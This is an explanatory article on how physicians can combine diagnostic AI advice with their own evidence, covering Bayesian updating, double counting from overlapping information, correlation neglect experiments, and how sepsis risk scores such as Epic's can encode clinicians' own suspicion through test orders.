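# How physicians combine AI diagnostic advice with their own judgement

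## How should a physician combine an AI's verdict with her own judgement?

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's data to give an opinion on which disease the patient has or may soon develop. In most clinical uses, a physician receives that opinion and then makes the diagnosis herself. By then she usually has some evidence already. She may have examined the patient, looked at the same scan, or ordered the blood test that the software used. Probability theory has an exact rule for combining two pieces of evidence, and the result depends on how far the two come from the same source.

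### Three kinds of diagnostic AI

Image classifiers take an image, such as a chest X-ray, CT scan or mammogram, and return a label, a score, or an outline around a suspicious region. Most are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of example images rather than following rules written by a person. Knowable Magazine contrasts them with the older alerts in electronic records that warn of dangerous drug interactions. A physician can check those alerts against her knowledge of pharmacology, and physicians override about half of them. A neural network's output typically comes without an explanation, so a radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot has to decide whether the mark is a false alarm or she has missed something.

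By early 2026 the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Clearance allows a device to be sold but doesn't show how widely it is used. Britain has better figures on use, because the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) surveys the head of every radiology department each year. In its 2025 census, published in June 2026, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help radiologists pick out features on scans. A department counts as using AI even if the software processes only a few of its scans.

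Risk scores use data from the patient's electronic record, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses, to produce a number or an alert, for example the probability that a patient on the ward will deteriorate. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into the record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict the course or the risks of inpatients. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Only about half of the hospitals replied to the survey, although the analysts weighted the answers to correct for this. Their definition of predictive AI also includes forecasts of missed appointments, so the 71% is an upper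 bound on the use of risk scores for diagnosis.

A physician using a language model types a question or describes a case, reads the answer, and can ask again, so she largely decides what information the model gets about the patient. The New York Times describes Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, who at first looked up facts on OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from published research. He now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

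The number of US clinicians using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a report on research published in *JAMA* in October 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports from the same study that only 13.9% of physicians' queries were about diagnosis, compared with 33.1% about treatment and management. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, so the figures are not fully independent of the company. They also do not carry over to Europe, because the service left the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, according to the Italian newspaper Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026).

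Physicians' own accounts suggest that most still do not use AI for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and February, 72% of US physicians said they used at least one AI tool in their work, most often to summarise research. Only 17% used one to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The figures for hospitals and departments are much higher, which is consistent with the survey because an institution can run a tool that few of its doctors consult.

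### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is the same for all three kinds of AI. It starts from the pretest probability, which is the probability that the patient has the disease before a given piece of evidence comes in. Suppose that one in ten patients with a certain complaint has a particular disease (the figures here are invented to keep the sums simple). The pretest probability is 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, meaning one patient with the disease for every nine without it. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns odds back into a probability.

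Odds are convenient because a physician can update them with new evidence by multiplying. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. If a blood test comes back positive in 80% of patients with the disease and 8% of patients without it, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 80 divided by 8, or 10. When the physician's patient tests positive, the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, and the probability from 10% to about 53%. The probability is still close to even after a seemingly strong test result because the disease was unlikely to begin with.

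Now an AI adds evidence from years of the patient's old records, which the physician has not read. It has found a pattern that is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it, a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds of disease double to 20 to 9, which is a probability of about 69% (20/29).

| Evidence taken into account | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
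| Positive blood test (times 10) | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Pattern in the old records (times 2) | 20 to 9 | 69% |

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such patients, 1,000 have the disease and 9,000 do not. The blood test is positive in 800 of the 1,000 and in 720 of the 9,000. If the pattern in the records occurs in 60% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without, then 480 of the 800 and 216 of the 720 show it. In total, 696 patients have both findings, and 480 of them, or 69%, have the disease.

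That count applied the rates of 60% and 30% to patients who had already tested positive, which assumes that the blood test result makes no difference to how often the pattern turns up. Two findings are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a patient has the disease, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. This assumption can fail if, for example, some other, harmless condition both triggers the blood test and leaves the same pattern in the records. The pattern will then be more frequent among healthy patients with a false positive test than among healthy patients in general. If 60% of the 720 healthy patients who tested positive had the pattern, that would be 432 patients, and the share of patients with the disease would be 480 out of 912, or 53%. The pattern would have added nothing to the blood test, even though on its own it still doubles the odds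 of disease.

A physician can multiply likelihood ratios only when the findings are conditionally independent. Otherwise, she needs the likelihood ratio of the new finding among patients who already have the earlier one, and hardly anyone publishes that figure.

### How researchers measure an AI's accuracy

Developers and researchers usually publish a measure of how well the AI performs alone. The most common is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the AI gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A score that is no better than a coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every diseased patient above every healthy one has an AUROC of 1.0. Suppose that three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.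 The diseased patient has the higher score in ten of the twelve pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so it would stay the same if every score were cut in half. An AI can have an excellent AUROC and still give a score of 40% to patients of whom 80% are ill. A physician who wants to use the score in a calculation also needs to know that it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 40% of patients with a score of 40% have the disease.

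Any such measure also requires deciding who really had the disease. Researchers mark each diagnosis right or wrong against a reference standard, which may be a biopsy, the patient's course over the following year, or the majority view of a panel of experts. A biopsy examines the tissue itself, but physicians take one mainly from patients who already look suspicious. A panel can judge every case, but if its members work from the same images as the AI and the physician, a tumour that does not show on the images will count as no tumour, and missing it will count as a correct diagnosis.

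### Why accuracy does not settle the weight

A physician should weight an AI's advice by what it adds to the information she already has, rather than by its accuracy. She should not defer to it just because its AUROC is higher than hers. Suppose two well-calibrated AIs assess the patient with the blood test, both starting from the same 10%. One receives only the old records and gives odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. The other receives the old records and the blood test, and gives 69%. Over many patients, the AI with the blood test will be much more accurate. But the two are equally useful to a physician who already has the test result, because the pattern in the records is the only new information she can get from either.

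She should handle the two figures differently. The evidence behind the 18% is all new to her, so she should divide the AI's odds by the pretest odds to recover its likelihood ratio of 2, then multiply her own odds of 10 to 9 by that ratio. She should leave the 69% as it stands because it already takes her blood test into account. If she also has contextual information, meaning something she knows about the patient that the AI was not given, such as a finding from the physical examination, she still has to factor it in.

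Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give this distinction a general form. They define the value of a source of information as the most that it could reduce the expected cost of wrong decisions if someone used it perfectly. Write v(H) for the value of what the human knows and v(A, H) for the value of the human's and the AI's information together. The marginal value of the AI is then

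v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

which is how much the AI could improve the decision beyond what the physician's own information allows. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of this marginal value to the AI's standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. A better benchmark result is therefore no guarantee of better help.

Their example at the high end is a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy people. A flag from either alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people are so numerous that false alarms far outnumber true ones. If both flag the patient and their flags are conditionally independent, the probability rises to 83.1%. Neither flag alone could justify treatment, but the two together probably can. Their example at the low end is an AI that summarises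 an X-ray an expert has already read. If its flag merely repeats hers, the probability stays at 6.5%.

These cases differ in overlap, the share of the AI's information that the physician already has. Overlap depends on both the physician and the software. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a person who combines evidence perfectly gains less from an AI the more she already knows. This may be part of why language models appeal to physicians working outside their own field. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries to OpenEvidence were on non-surgical topics. But physicians are also less able to notice a wrong answer outside their field.

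A physician's own reading still has value when she is less accurate than the AI. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans, where radiologists find 90%. The radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses, because the two miss different nodules.

To combine an AI's verdict with her own judgement perfectly, a physician would have to know how reliable each is and when they tend to be right or wrong together. Amin and colleagues think that people in most real settings are far from knowing all this. In their model, the actual benefit of AI assistance is its marginal value minus a penalty for using the advice badly. When the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the physician does better without the AI.

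They describe two ways a physician can incur that penalty even when the software has no fault. She double counts when she lets the same evidence change the diagnosis twice, for example by taking the AI's 69% and raising it because of a blood test that the figure already includes. She discounts her own assessment when she gives up what she knows for advice that left it out, for example by accepting 18% from an AI that never received the positive test.

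## What goes wrong when the AI has already used the test result?

The AI that received both the old records and the blood test put the patient's odds of disease at 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. Suppose the physician doesn't know that the AI used the test. She sees a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 10 and multiplies the AI's odds by 10, the usual way to include a finding. Her odds become 200 to 9, a probability of about 96%.

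The patient is no more likely to be ill than before. Of the 10,000 patients in the earlier count, 696 had both a positive test and the pattern in their records, and 216 of those were healthy. A physician who believes each of these patients has a 96% chance of being ill would expect only about 30 of them to be healthy. If she gives all 696 a risky treatment, she treats about seven times as many healthy people as she thinks.

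Double counting can reverse the effect of the advice. Another 824 patients tested positive but did not have the pattern, and 320 of them had the disease, so the AI gives 39% for these patients. The physician's estimate from the blood test was 53%, and she should lower it to 39%. If she then multiplies the odds by 10 again for the blood test, she raises her estimate to 86%.

The error exaggerates the effect of any shared evidence, including evidence against disease. A negative blood test occurs in 20% of patients with the disease and 92% of patients without it, a likelihood ratio of about 0.22. A patient with a negative test and the pattern in the records has a 4.6% probability of disease. A physician who counts the negative test twice estimates 1%, and may send home a patient she would otherwise have kept under observation.

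### Agreement on a rare disease

A physician can make the same mistake without doing any arithmetic, by treating the AI's agreement as confirmation. In the rare-disease example from Amin and colleagues, the probability of disease was 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two conditionally independent flags. Counting patients shows how much of that rise depends on the flags being independent.

In a million people, 1,000 have the disease and 999,000 do not. The physician flags 700 of the sick and 9,990 of the healthy, so 6.5% of the people she flags have the disease. If the AI's flags are conditionally independent of hers, the AI also flags 70% of those 700 sick people, or 490, and 1% of those 9,990 healthy people, or about 100. About 590 people then have both flags, and 83% of them have the disease. But if both flags rest wholly on the same evidence, the AI flags exactly the people she has already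 flagged, and the probability of disease stays at 6.5%.

Much of the benefit disappears well before the overlap is complete. Suppose the AI repeats 10% of the physician's false alarms instead of 1%, perhaps because both sometimes mistake the same harmless shadow on a scan for disease. Both then flag 999 healthy people, and the probability of disease after two flags falls to 33%.

| Physician's false alarms that the AI repeats | Sick people with both flags | Healthy people with both flags | Probability of disease |
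|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (conditionally independent) | 490 | 100 | 83% |
| 10% | 490 | 999 | 33% |
| 100% (same evidence) | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |

In all three rows the AI detects 70% of cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy people, so a developer who tests the AI by itself would get the same results in each. A physician who assumes the AI's advice is independent of the test result puts the probability of illness at 83% in every row, but in the last row fewer than 7 in 100 of the patients she gives this probability are ill.

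### Splitting the benefit from the misuse

Amin and colleagues prove that the AI's benefit exactly equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misuse when error is measured by a Bregman loss, a family of measures that includes squared error. Under squared error, a physician who gives a probability p scores (1 − p)² if the patient has the disease and p² if not, so lower is better. The penalty is then the average squared difference between the probability she gives and the one she would give if she used the same information perfectly.

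We can calculate the split for the 1,520 patients who tested positive. Without the AI, the physician gives each of them a probability of 53%, and her average loss is 0.2493. If she uses the AI perfectly, she gives 69% to those with the pattern and 39% to those without it, and her loss falls to 0.2268. The marginal value of the AI is the difference, 0.0225. If she double counts the test result, she gives the two groups 96% and 86%. The penalty for this is 0.1553, nearly seven times the marginal value, and it raises her loss to 0.3821, which is higher than her loss without the AI.

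Extra information can't do harm on average if a physician combines evidence perfectly, because she can always ignore it. In this framework, any harm from AI advice therefore comes from how physicians use it.

### The cost of ignoring overlap

Amin and colleagues build a model in which they can vary the overlap, to see when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. In the model, the physician estimates a quantity, such as how far a disease has advanced, rather than answering yes or no. The evidence consists of many cues, each equal to the true value plus an independent random error. The physician and the AI each average the cues they have, and some cues may be available to both.

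The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Twice as many cues give twice the precision. The symbols are:

- τ₀, the precision of what everyone knows about such patients before any cue comes in (the equivalent of the pretest probability);
- τ_H, the precision of the physician's own reading, H;
- τ_A, the precision of the AI's output, A;
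- λ, the overlap coefficient, which is the number of the AI's cues that the physician also has, divided by the number of all the AI's cues;
- T, the sum τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

If the AI averages three cues and the physician already has two of them, λ is 2/3.

The physician in this model knows all three precisions. Her only error is to treat A and H as conditionally independent, which economists call correlation neglect. She therefore averages the starting estimate, her own reading and the AI's output with weights τ₀/T, τ_H/T and τ_A/T. If the two sources were independent, these weights would be the best possible, and her expected squared error would be 1/T.

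But her reading and the AI's output contain some of the same cues, so their errors tend to point the same way and cancel out less than she assumes. The covariance of the two errors, a measure of how far they move together, is λ/τ_H. The usual formula for the variance of a sum adds twice this covariance multiplied by both weights, or 2 × (τ_H/T) × (τ_A/T) × (λ/τ_H). This simplifies to 2λτ_A/T², and her expected loss is

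1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

Without the AI, her expected loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). The AI alone has an expected loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

When τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 2/3, a physician working alone has a loss of 0.500. Adding a weak AI with a precision of 0.3 makes T equal to 2.3 and raises her loss slightly, to 0.435 + 0.076, or about 0.510. With a stronger AI, of precision 1, T is 3 and her loss is 0.333 + 0.148, or about 0.481, which is better than working alone.

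| Precision of the AI | Physician alone | Physician with AI, ignoring overlap | Physician with AI, used perfectly | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.769 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.427 | 0.435 |

When the AI's precision is above about 1.11, the AI alone does better than a physician who uses its advice but ignores the overlap. Her results keep improving as the AI improves, but more slowly than the AI's own. A physician who used the advice perfectly would still beat the AI alone in the last row, so in this model the only reason to leave the physician out is that she ignores the overlap.

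To make the best use of the AI's output, she has to remove the part she could have predicted from her own reading. The remainder is new to her and has precision (1 − λ)²/(1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H), which is 0.2 for the stronger AI in the example. Even if she already knows how large the overlap is, she could do better by recording each of her cues separately and learning which two the AI had used. She could then subtract those two from the AI's average and recover the third cue intact, with a precision of 1/3 and a loss of 0.429.

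The harm in the table is small, and it stays small for other values: under the formula, ignoring overlap can never raise her loss by more than 12.5% above what it was without the AI. For the patients with the positive blood test, the increase was 53%. These figures differ partly because an average always lies between the numbers being averaged, whereas when a physician multiplies odds, each repetition of the same result pushes the probability further towards 0% or 100%. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the formula is therefore more useful for predicting when double counting does harm than for estimating how much harm it does.

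### Overlaps of one half and three quarters

A weak AI adds to T, which lowers the first term of the physician's loss formula by about τ_A/(τ₀ + τ_H)². It also introduces the second term, which raises her loss by about 2λτ_A/(τ₀ + τ_H)². The two effects are equal when the overlap, λ, is one half. If the physician has less than half of the AI's cues, any AI helps her, however weak, even if she ignores the overlap completely. Above one half, the AI helps only when its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). In the example, that threshold is 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67.

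As the overlap grows, the AI has to be stronger before it helps her, and it takes less strength for the AI alone to overtake the two together. Between the two limits lies the range of complementarity, where the physician with AI does better than both the physician alone and the AI alone. In the example it runs from 0.67 to 1.11. It disappears altogether at an overlap of

1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)),

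which is 3/4 when both precisions are 1. Beyond that point, the AI harms her for as long as it is weaker than she is, and once it is stronger it does better without her.

The second limit depends on the physician's expertise. The limit is 0.75 if her precision is 1, 0.9 if her precision is 4, and 0.6 if her precision is 0.25. The limit of one half is the same for every physician in this model. Amin and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI to predict what physicians miss, which would lower the overlap.

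They also conclude that an AI that keeps improving must eventually do better alone, unless physicians learn to use it better. This holds only if the AI can gather more evidence than the physician has. In their own model, the AI can't access some cues, such as certain observations made in person. If those cues make up enough of the physician's knowledge, the AI will never overtake her, even if it uses every available record.

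### Laboratory evidence for correlation neglect

Economists had found evidence that people ignore overlap before anyone applied the idea to medical AI. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants at the University of Bonn, mostly students, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an estimate that was right on average but subject to random error, and one group of participants saw all four.

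The other group saw the first computer's estimate directly and received the rest through three intermediaries, which were also computers. Each intermediary reported the average of the first computer's estimate and one of the others. In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so this group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since they knew the first estimate was 12, they could work out the other three. For example, if the average of 12 and the second estimate was 10.5, the second estimate was 9. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the best guess for both was 7.75, the mean of the four original estimates. Anyone who averaged the four numbers this group saw would say 9.88, because all four include the 12.

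The median guess was 8 in the group that saw the original estimates and 9.1 in the group that saw the averages. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting. Participants earned more for accurate guesses, and in the basic version of the experiment the group that saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of the average performance pay. All participants had passed a quiz on how the intermediaries worked before they began.

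Enke and Zimmermann also scored each participant's neglect on a scale where 0 means treating the shared estimate correctly and 1 means ignoring the overlap completely. In the online appendix, they report median scores of 0.68 for the group that saw the averages and 0.05 for the other group. Most people either worked out the original estimates or just averaged the four reports, and few were in between. When the experimenters tripled the reward, participants took longer to answer, but the median score only fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

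In the task with the estimates 12, 9, 10 and 0, the true number was 10, so the people who double counted came closer to it than those who reasoned correctly. This was luck, but it shows why experience may not correct the error. The shared source is right on average, so giving it too much weight makes guesses vary too much without making them consistently too high or too low. In a further experiment, Enke and Zimmermann let participants trade on their guesses and told them the true value after each round, but the participants learned little or nothing from this feedback.

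Further versions of the experiment suggest that people fail to notice the overlap more often than they get the calculation wrong. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one intermediary. It returned when three intermediaries passed on the two computers' estimates, although the calculation was no harder. It shrank when participants switched between the two arrangements from task to task and were told to watch which one applied.

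The version in which the error disappeared most resembles the case of a physician with one test result and one AI. In that version, the intermediary's report was already the right answer, as the AI's 69% is for the patient with the blood test, and participants saw that they didn't need to adjust it. But they knew exactly what the intermediary had averaged. A physician often doesn't know which data the AI used, and she usually has to keep track of many more than two findings. The experiments make it plausible that physicians double count, but none of the participants was diagnosing a patient.

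The students' results also suggest a correction to the model of Amin and colleagues, which assumes that physicians ignore overlap completely. If physicians differ in this as the students did, an AI with high overlap would harm some physicians in a department and help others, and the department's average could look unchanged.

### From estimates to yes-or-no diagnoses

Most diagnoses are yes-or-no decisions, and physicians make more than one kind of mistake. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same six researchers, covers both points. In its model, a person chooses between two answers, and she may give the AI's evidence too much or too little weight as well as ignoring the overlap. A weight β of 1 means she takes the AI's evidence at full strength. A weight below 1 means she shows automation neglect, which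 is giving the AI's advice too little weight relative to her own assessment.

If she ignores overlap completely, an AI can make her less accurate only when λ is greater than 1 − β/2. When she gives the AI full weight, this limit is one half, as it was before the move to yes-or-no decisions. If she gives the AI half the weight it deserves, the limit rises to three quarters, because she also halves the weight of the evidence she counts twice, which partly offsets the double counting.

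Suppose a physician is right 76.0% of the time alone and an AI is right 65% of the time, with an overlap of 0.9. Under the formula of Kong and colleagues, her accuracy falls to 75.1% if she gives the AI's advice full weight and to 75.8% if she gives it half weight. A hospital that persuaded her to trust this AI more would make her diagnoses worse, though the same persuasion would help with a strong AI that brings mostly new evidence.

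The limit of three quarters does not hold up as well. When both answers are initially equally likely, Kong and colleagues find some range of complementarity unless the overlap is complete. When one answer is likelier than the other, they again find a point below complete overlap where the range disappears, though they prove this only for moderate imbalances. They also show that an AI that fails to improve the physician's accuracy at even odds fails to improve it at any other pretest probability, including when the disease is rare.

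But accuracy is a poor measure for rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, a physician who declares everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time. The second model also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, which few physicians or patients would do.

Both papers also assume that cues have normally distributed errors. This is a reasonable approximation when a judgement rests on many small pieces of evidence, but it fits less well when one biopsy determines the diagnosis. Kong and colleagues allow some cues to be more informative than others and weight the overlap accordingly. A physician who has read one of the AI's twenty inputs may have most of the AI's information if that input is the decisive test, so a list of inputs is not enough to calculate λ.

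### Whether overlap is stable, and how large it is

The first paper treats overlap as a property of the medical field that stays roughly the same as AI improves. Its reasoning is that an AI draws its cues at random from everything it can access. If the physician knows two thirds of that material, about two thirds of the AI's cues will be familiar to her, whether it uses thirty or three hundred. Amin and colleagues point out that this fails when the AI gains access to new kinds of data, such as readings from another sensor, or when physicians change what they pay attention to. Random drawing is also a strong assumption, because developers choose their data, and they often choose what hospitals already record, which physicians also read.

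The second paper gives reason to doubt that overlap is so stable. Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two 2024 language models. They estimated overlap from how closely human and AI performance moved together across questions. Overlap was 0.071 for the stronger model, GPT-4o, and 0.127 for the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b, a statistically significant difference. It also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to about zero in moral reasoning.

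All of these figures are far below one half, so double counting could have caused little error. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI. Their main error was automation neglect. They gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data also show that they didn't ignore the overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to tell how well they allowed for it.

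The overlap could be much larger in medicine, particularly when a radiologist and an AI examine the same image. Neither paper contains an estimate for any clinical task, and Kong and colleagues warn that their figures from the quiz may not apply to medicine. To produce an estimate, researchers would need the physician's probability with and without the AI, the AI's own probability, and the reference standard for each case. Kong and colleagues note that the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues collected data of this kind in an experiment with radiologists.

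## How can a physician tell what the AI's score already contains?

A physician has to know what went into an AI's output to judge how far it overlaps with her own evidence. This is hardest with risk scores, because the hospital records they draw on contain both measurements of the patient, such as temperature and blood test results, and records of what physicians and nurses did, such as the tests they ordered and the drugs they gave. A physician who orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, usually does so because she suspects an infection. If the software uses that order as a predictor, her suspicion affects the score long before the laboratory reports a result.

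### Orders and results

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) calls entries of this second kind clinician-initiated data. A non-routine test order reflects a physician's decision, while the result reflects the state of the patient's body. In the paper's example, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual time. Someone who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient, and that worry predicts survival better than the count does.

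Two members of that team had earlier measured how common this is. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year in 2005 and 2006. For 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the result predicted three-year survival with how well the hour, weekday and frequency of the order predicted it. Whether a test was ordered at all was significantly associated with survival, in the statistical sense, for 233 of the 272 tests. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did in 118 of the 174 tests for which they could compare the two. The records are now twenty years old and the study predicted survival rather than diagnoses, so these figures don't measure how much a current diagnostic score depends on physicians' orders.

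Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained neural networks on billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. A bill shows that a patient had a troponin test, which looks for heart damage, but not the result. Using only the first day's charges and some basic details known at admission, the networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89. A published model that used the full record, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results, had reached 0.95. The gap was similar for readmission within 30 days (0.71 against 0.77) and for stays of a week or more (0.82 against 0.86).

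Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model has to beat their figures before anyone can claim that it guides physicians rather than drawing on what they already suspect. The comparison is rough, though, because the published model covered only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, whereas the billing data stopped at the end of the first calendar day. Much of the networks' accuracy also came from basic details such as age, which don't depend on a physician's suspicion. The rise from 0.89 to 0.95 is substantial, since it cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs of patients from 11% to 5%. The full record clearly added something, although some of that may have come from the physicians' own notes.

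### From a blood culture to an alert

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Many US hospitals run software that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. We can follow one alert through such a system, again with invented figures.

Suppose one in twenty patients on a ward has sepsis, so the odds are 1 to 19. At 2 p.m. a physician finds a patient newly confused, with cold hands. If these signs are five times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it, the patient's odds rise to 5 to 19, a probability of 21%. The physician orders a blood culture at 2:05, and the record stores the type and time of the order.

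The software recalculates at 2:15. In the patient records used to train it, physicians had ordered cultures for 50% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without, so an order has a likelihood ratio of 5. The software's score had been 5% because it has no entry for the confusion or the cold hands, and the order now raises the score to 21%. This is above the hospital's alert threshold of 20%, and a minute later an alert appears on the physician's screen.

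| Time | Event | Physician's probability | Software's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | She examines the patient | 21% | 5% |
| 2:05 | She orders a blood culture | 21% | 5% |
| 2:15 | The software processes the order | 21% | 21% |
| 2:16 | She takes the alert for independent evidence | 57% | 21% |

The physician's estimate should stay at 21% after the alert. The software would not have sent it without her order, and the order followed from her examination, so it adds nothing to what she already found. If she counts her own suspicion twice, her odds rise to 25 to 19, or 57%. The alert looks like a second opinion because it comes from a computer, arrives after she has made up her mind, and gives a number without a reason.

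The same alert can be more useful to a colleague who takes over in the evening and has not yet seen the patient. She learns from it that somebody was worried, though she could also learn this from the list of orders. The software also gives each culture the weight of an average physician's order, so the score may rise just as much when a physician orders one only because a hospital protocol requires it.

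A test order can even keep a score high after the physician has stopped suspecting the condition that prompted it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a physician who orders a test because she fears a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model that relies on the order may still rate the patient as high risk. She may then investigate further to find out what the software has detected, although it has detected only her earlier concern.

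In the worked example, the physician could find the overlap by checking how the score changed over time. It rose from 5% before her order to 21% after it, and nothing else had happened in between. If the score had reached 21% before anyone ordered anything, it would have been based on measurements, some of which she might not have seen. This check is less conclusive on a real ward, because many entries change within the same 15 minutes.

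### Sepsis scores before and after physicians act

Researchers can run the same check on thousands of patients by discarding every score produced after the physician first acted. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model's predictors included antibiotics, which physicians give when they already suspect an infection.

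Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this first version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted all scores up to when a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a physician had recognised the condition. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, a summary of the study, adds that signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases. A conventional evaluation would therefore have credited the model with many scores that came too late to give the physician new information.

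Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, Michigan Engineering, 2024). The fall to 0.47 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because any model would probably do worse earlier in a stay, when the record contains less data and the patient may be less ill. Either way, the score was no use to a physician who had not yet suspected sepsis.

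Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022, and it performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They treated the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test physicians use when they suspect sepsis) as the moment of recognition, then repeated their analysis using only the scores from before that order.

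| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before recognition | Median lead over recognition, in correctly flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

A physician who receives an alert therefore needs to know which version produced it. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

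Even the new version's score may reflect some of the physician's own suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists this version's inputs, which include vital signs, laboratory values, medication, procedures and nurses' assessments. A physician who reads "medication" on that list can't tell whether the antibiotic she started an hour ago has changed the score. Staff may also act on a worry, for instance by assessing the patient more often, before they place any of the three orders that Wong and colleagues looked for.

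Their AUROCs also describe whole hospital stays, whereas a physician at the bedside sees one score at one moment. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied the new version to 31,951 hospital stays. They got an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when they treated every score as a separate prediction. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at their four sites, to between 0.72 and 0.83 over the whole stay. They compared the model with physicians' recognition only per stay, so their results don't show how informative a single early score is.

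The physician's suspicion enters a second time through the reference standard. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ damage and someone had also ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis but nobody suspects it, a high score counts as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case, which makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came in, which suggests that the effect was small.

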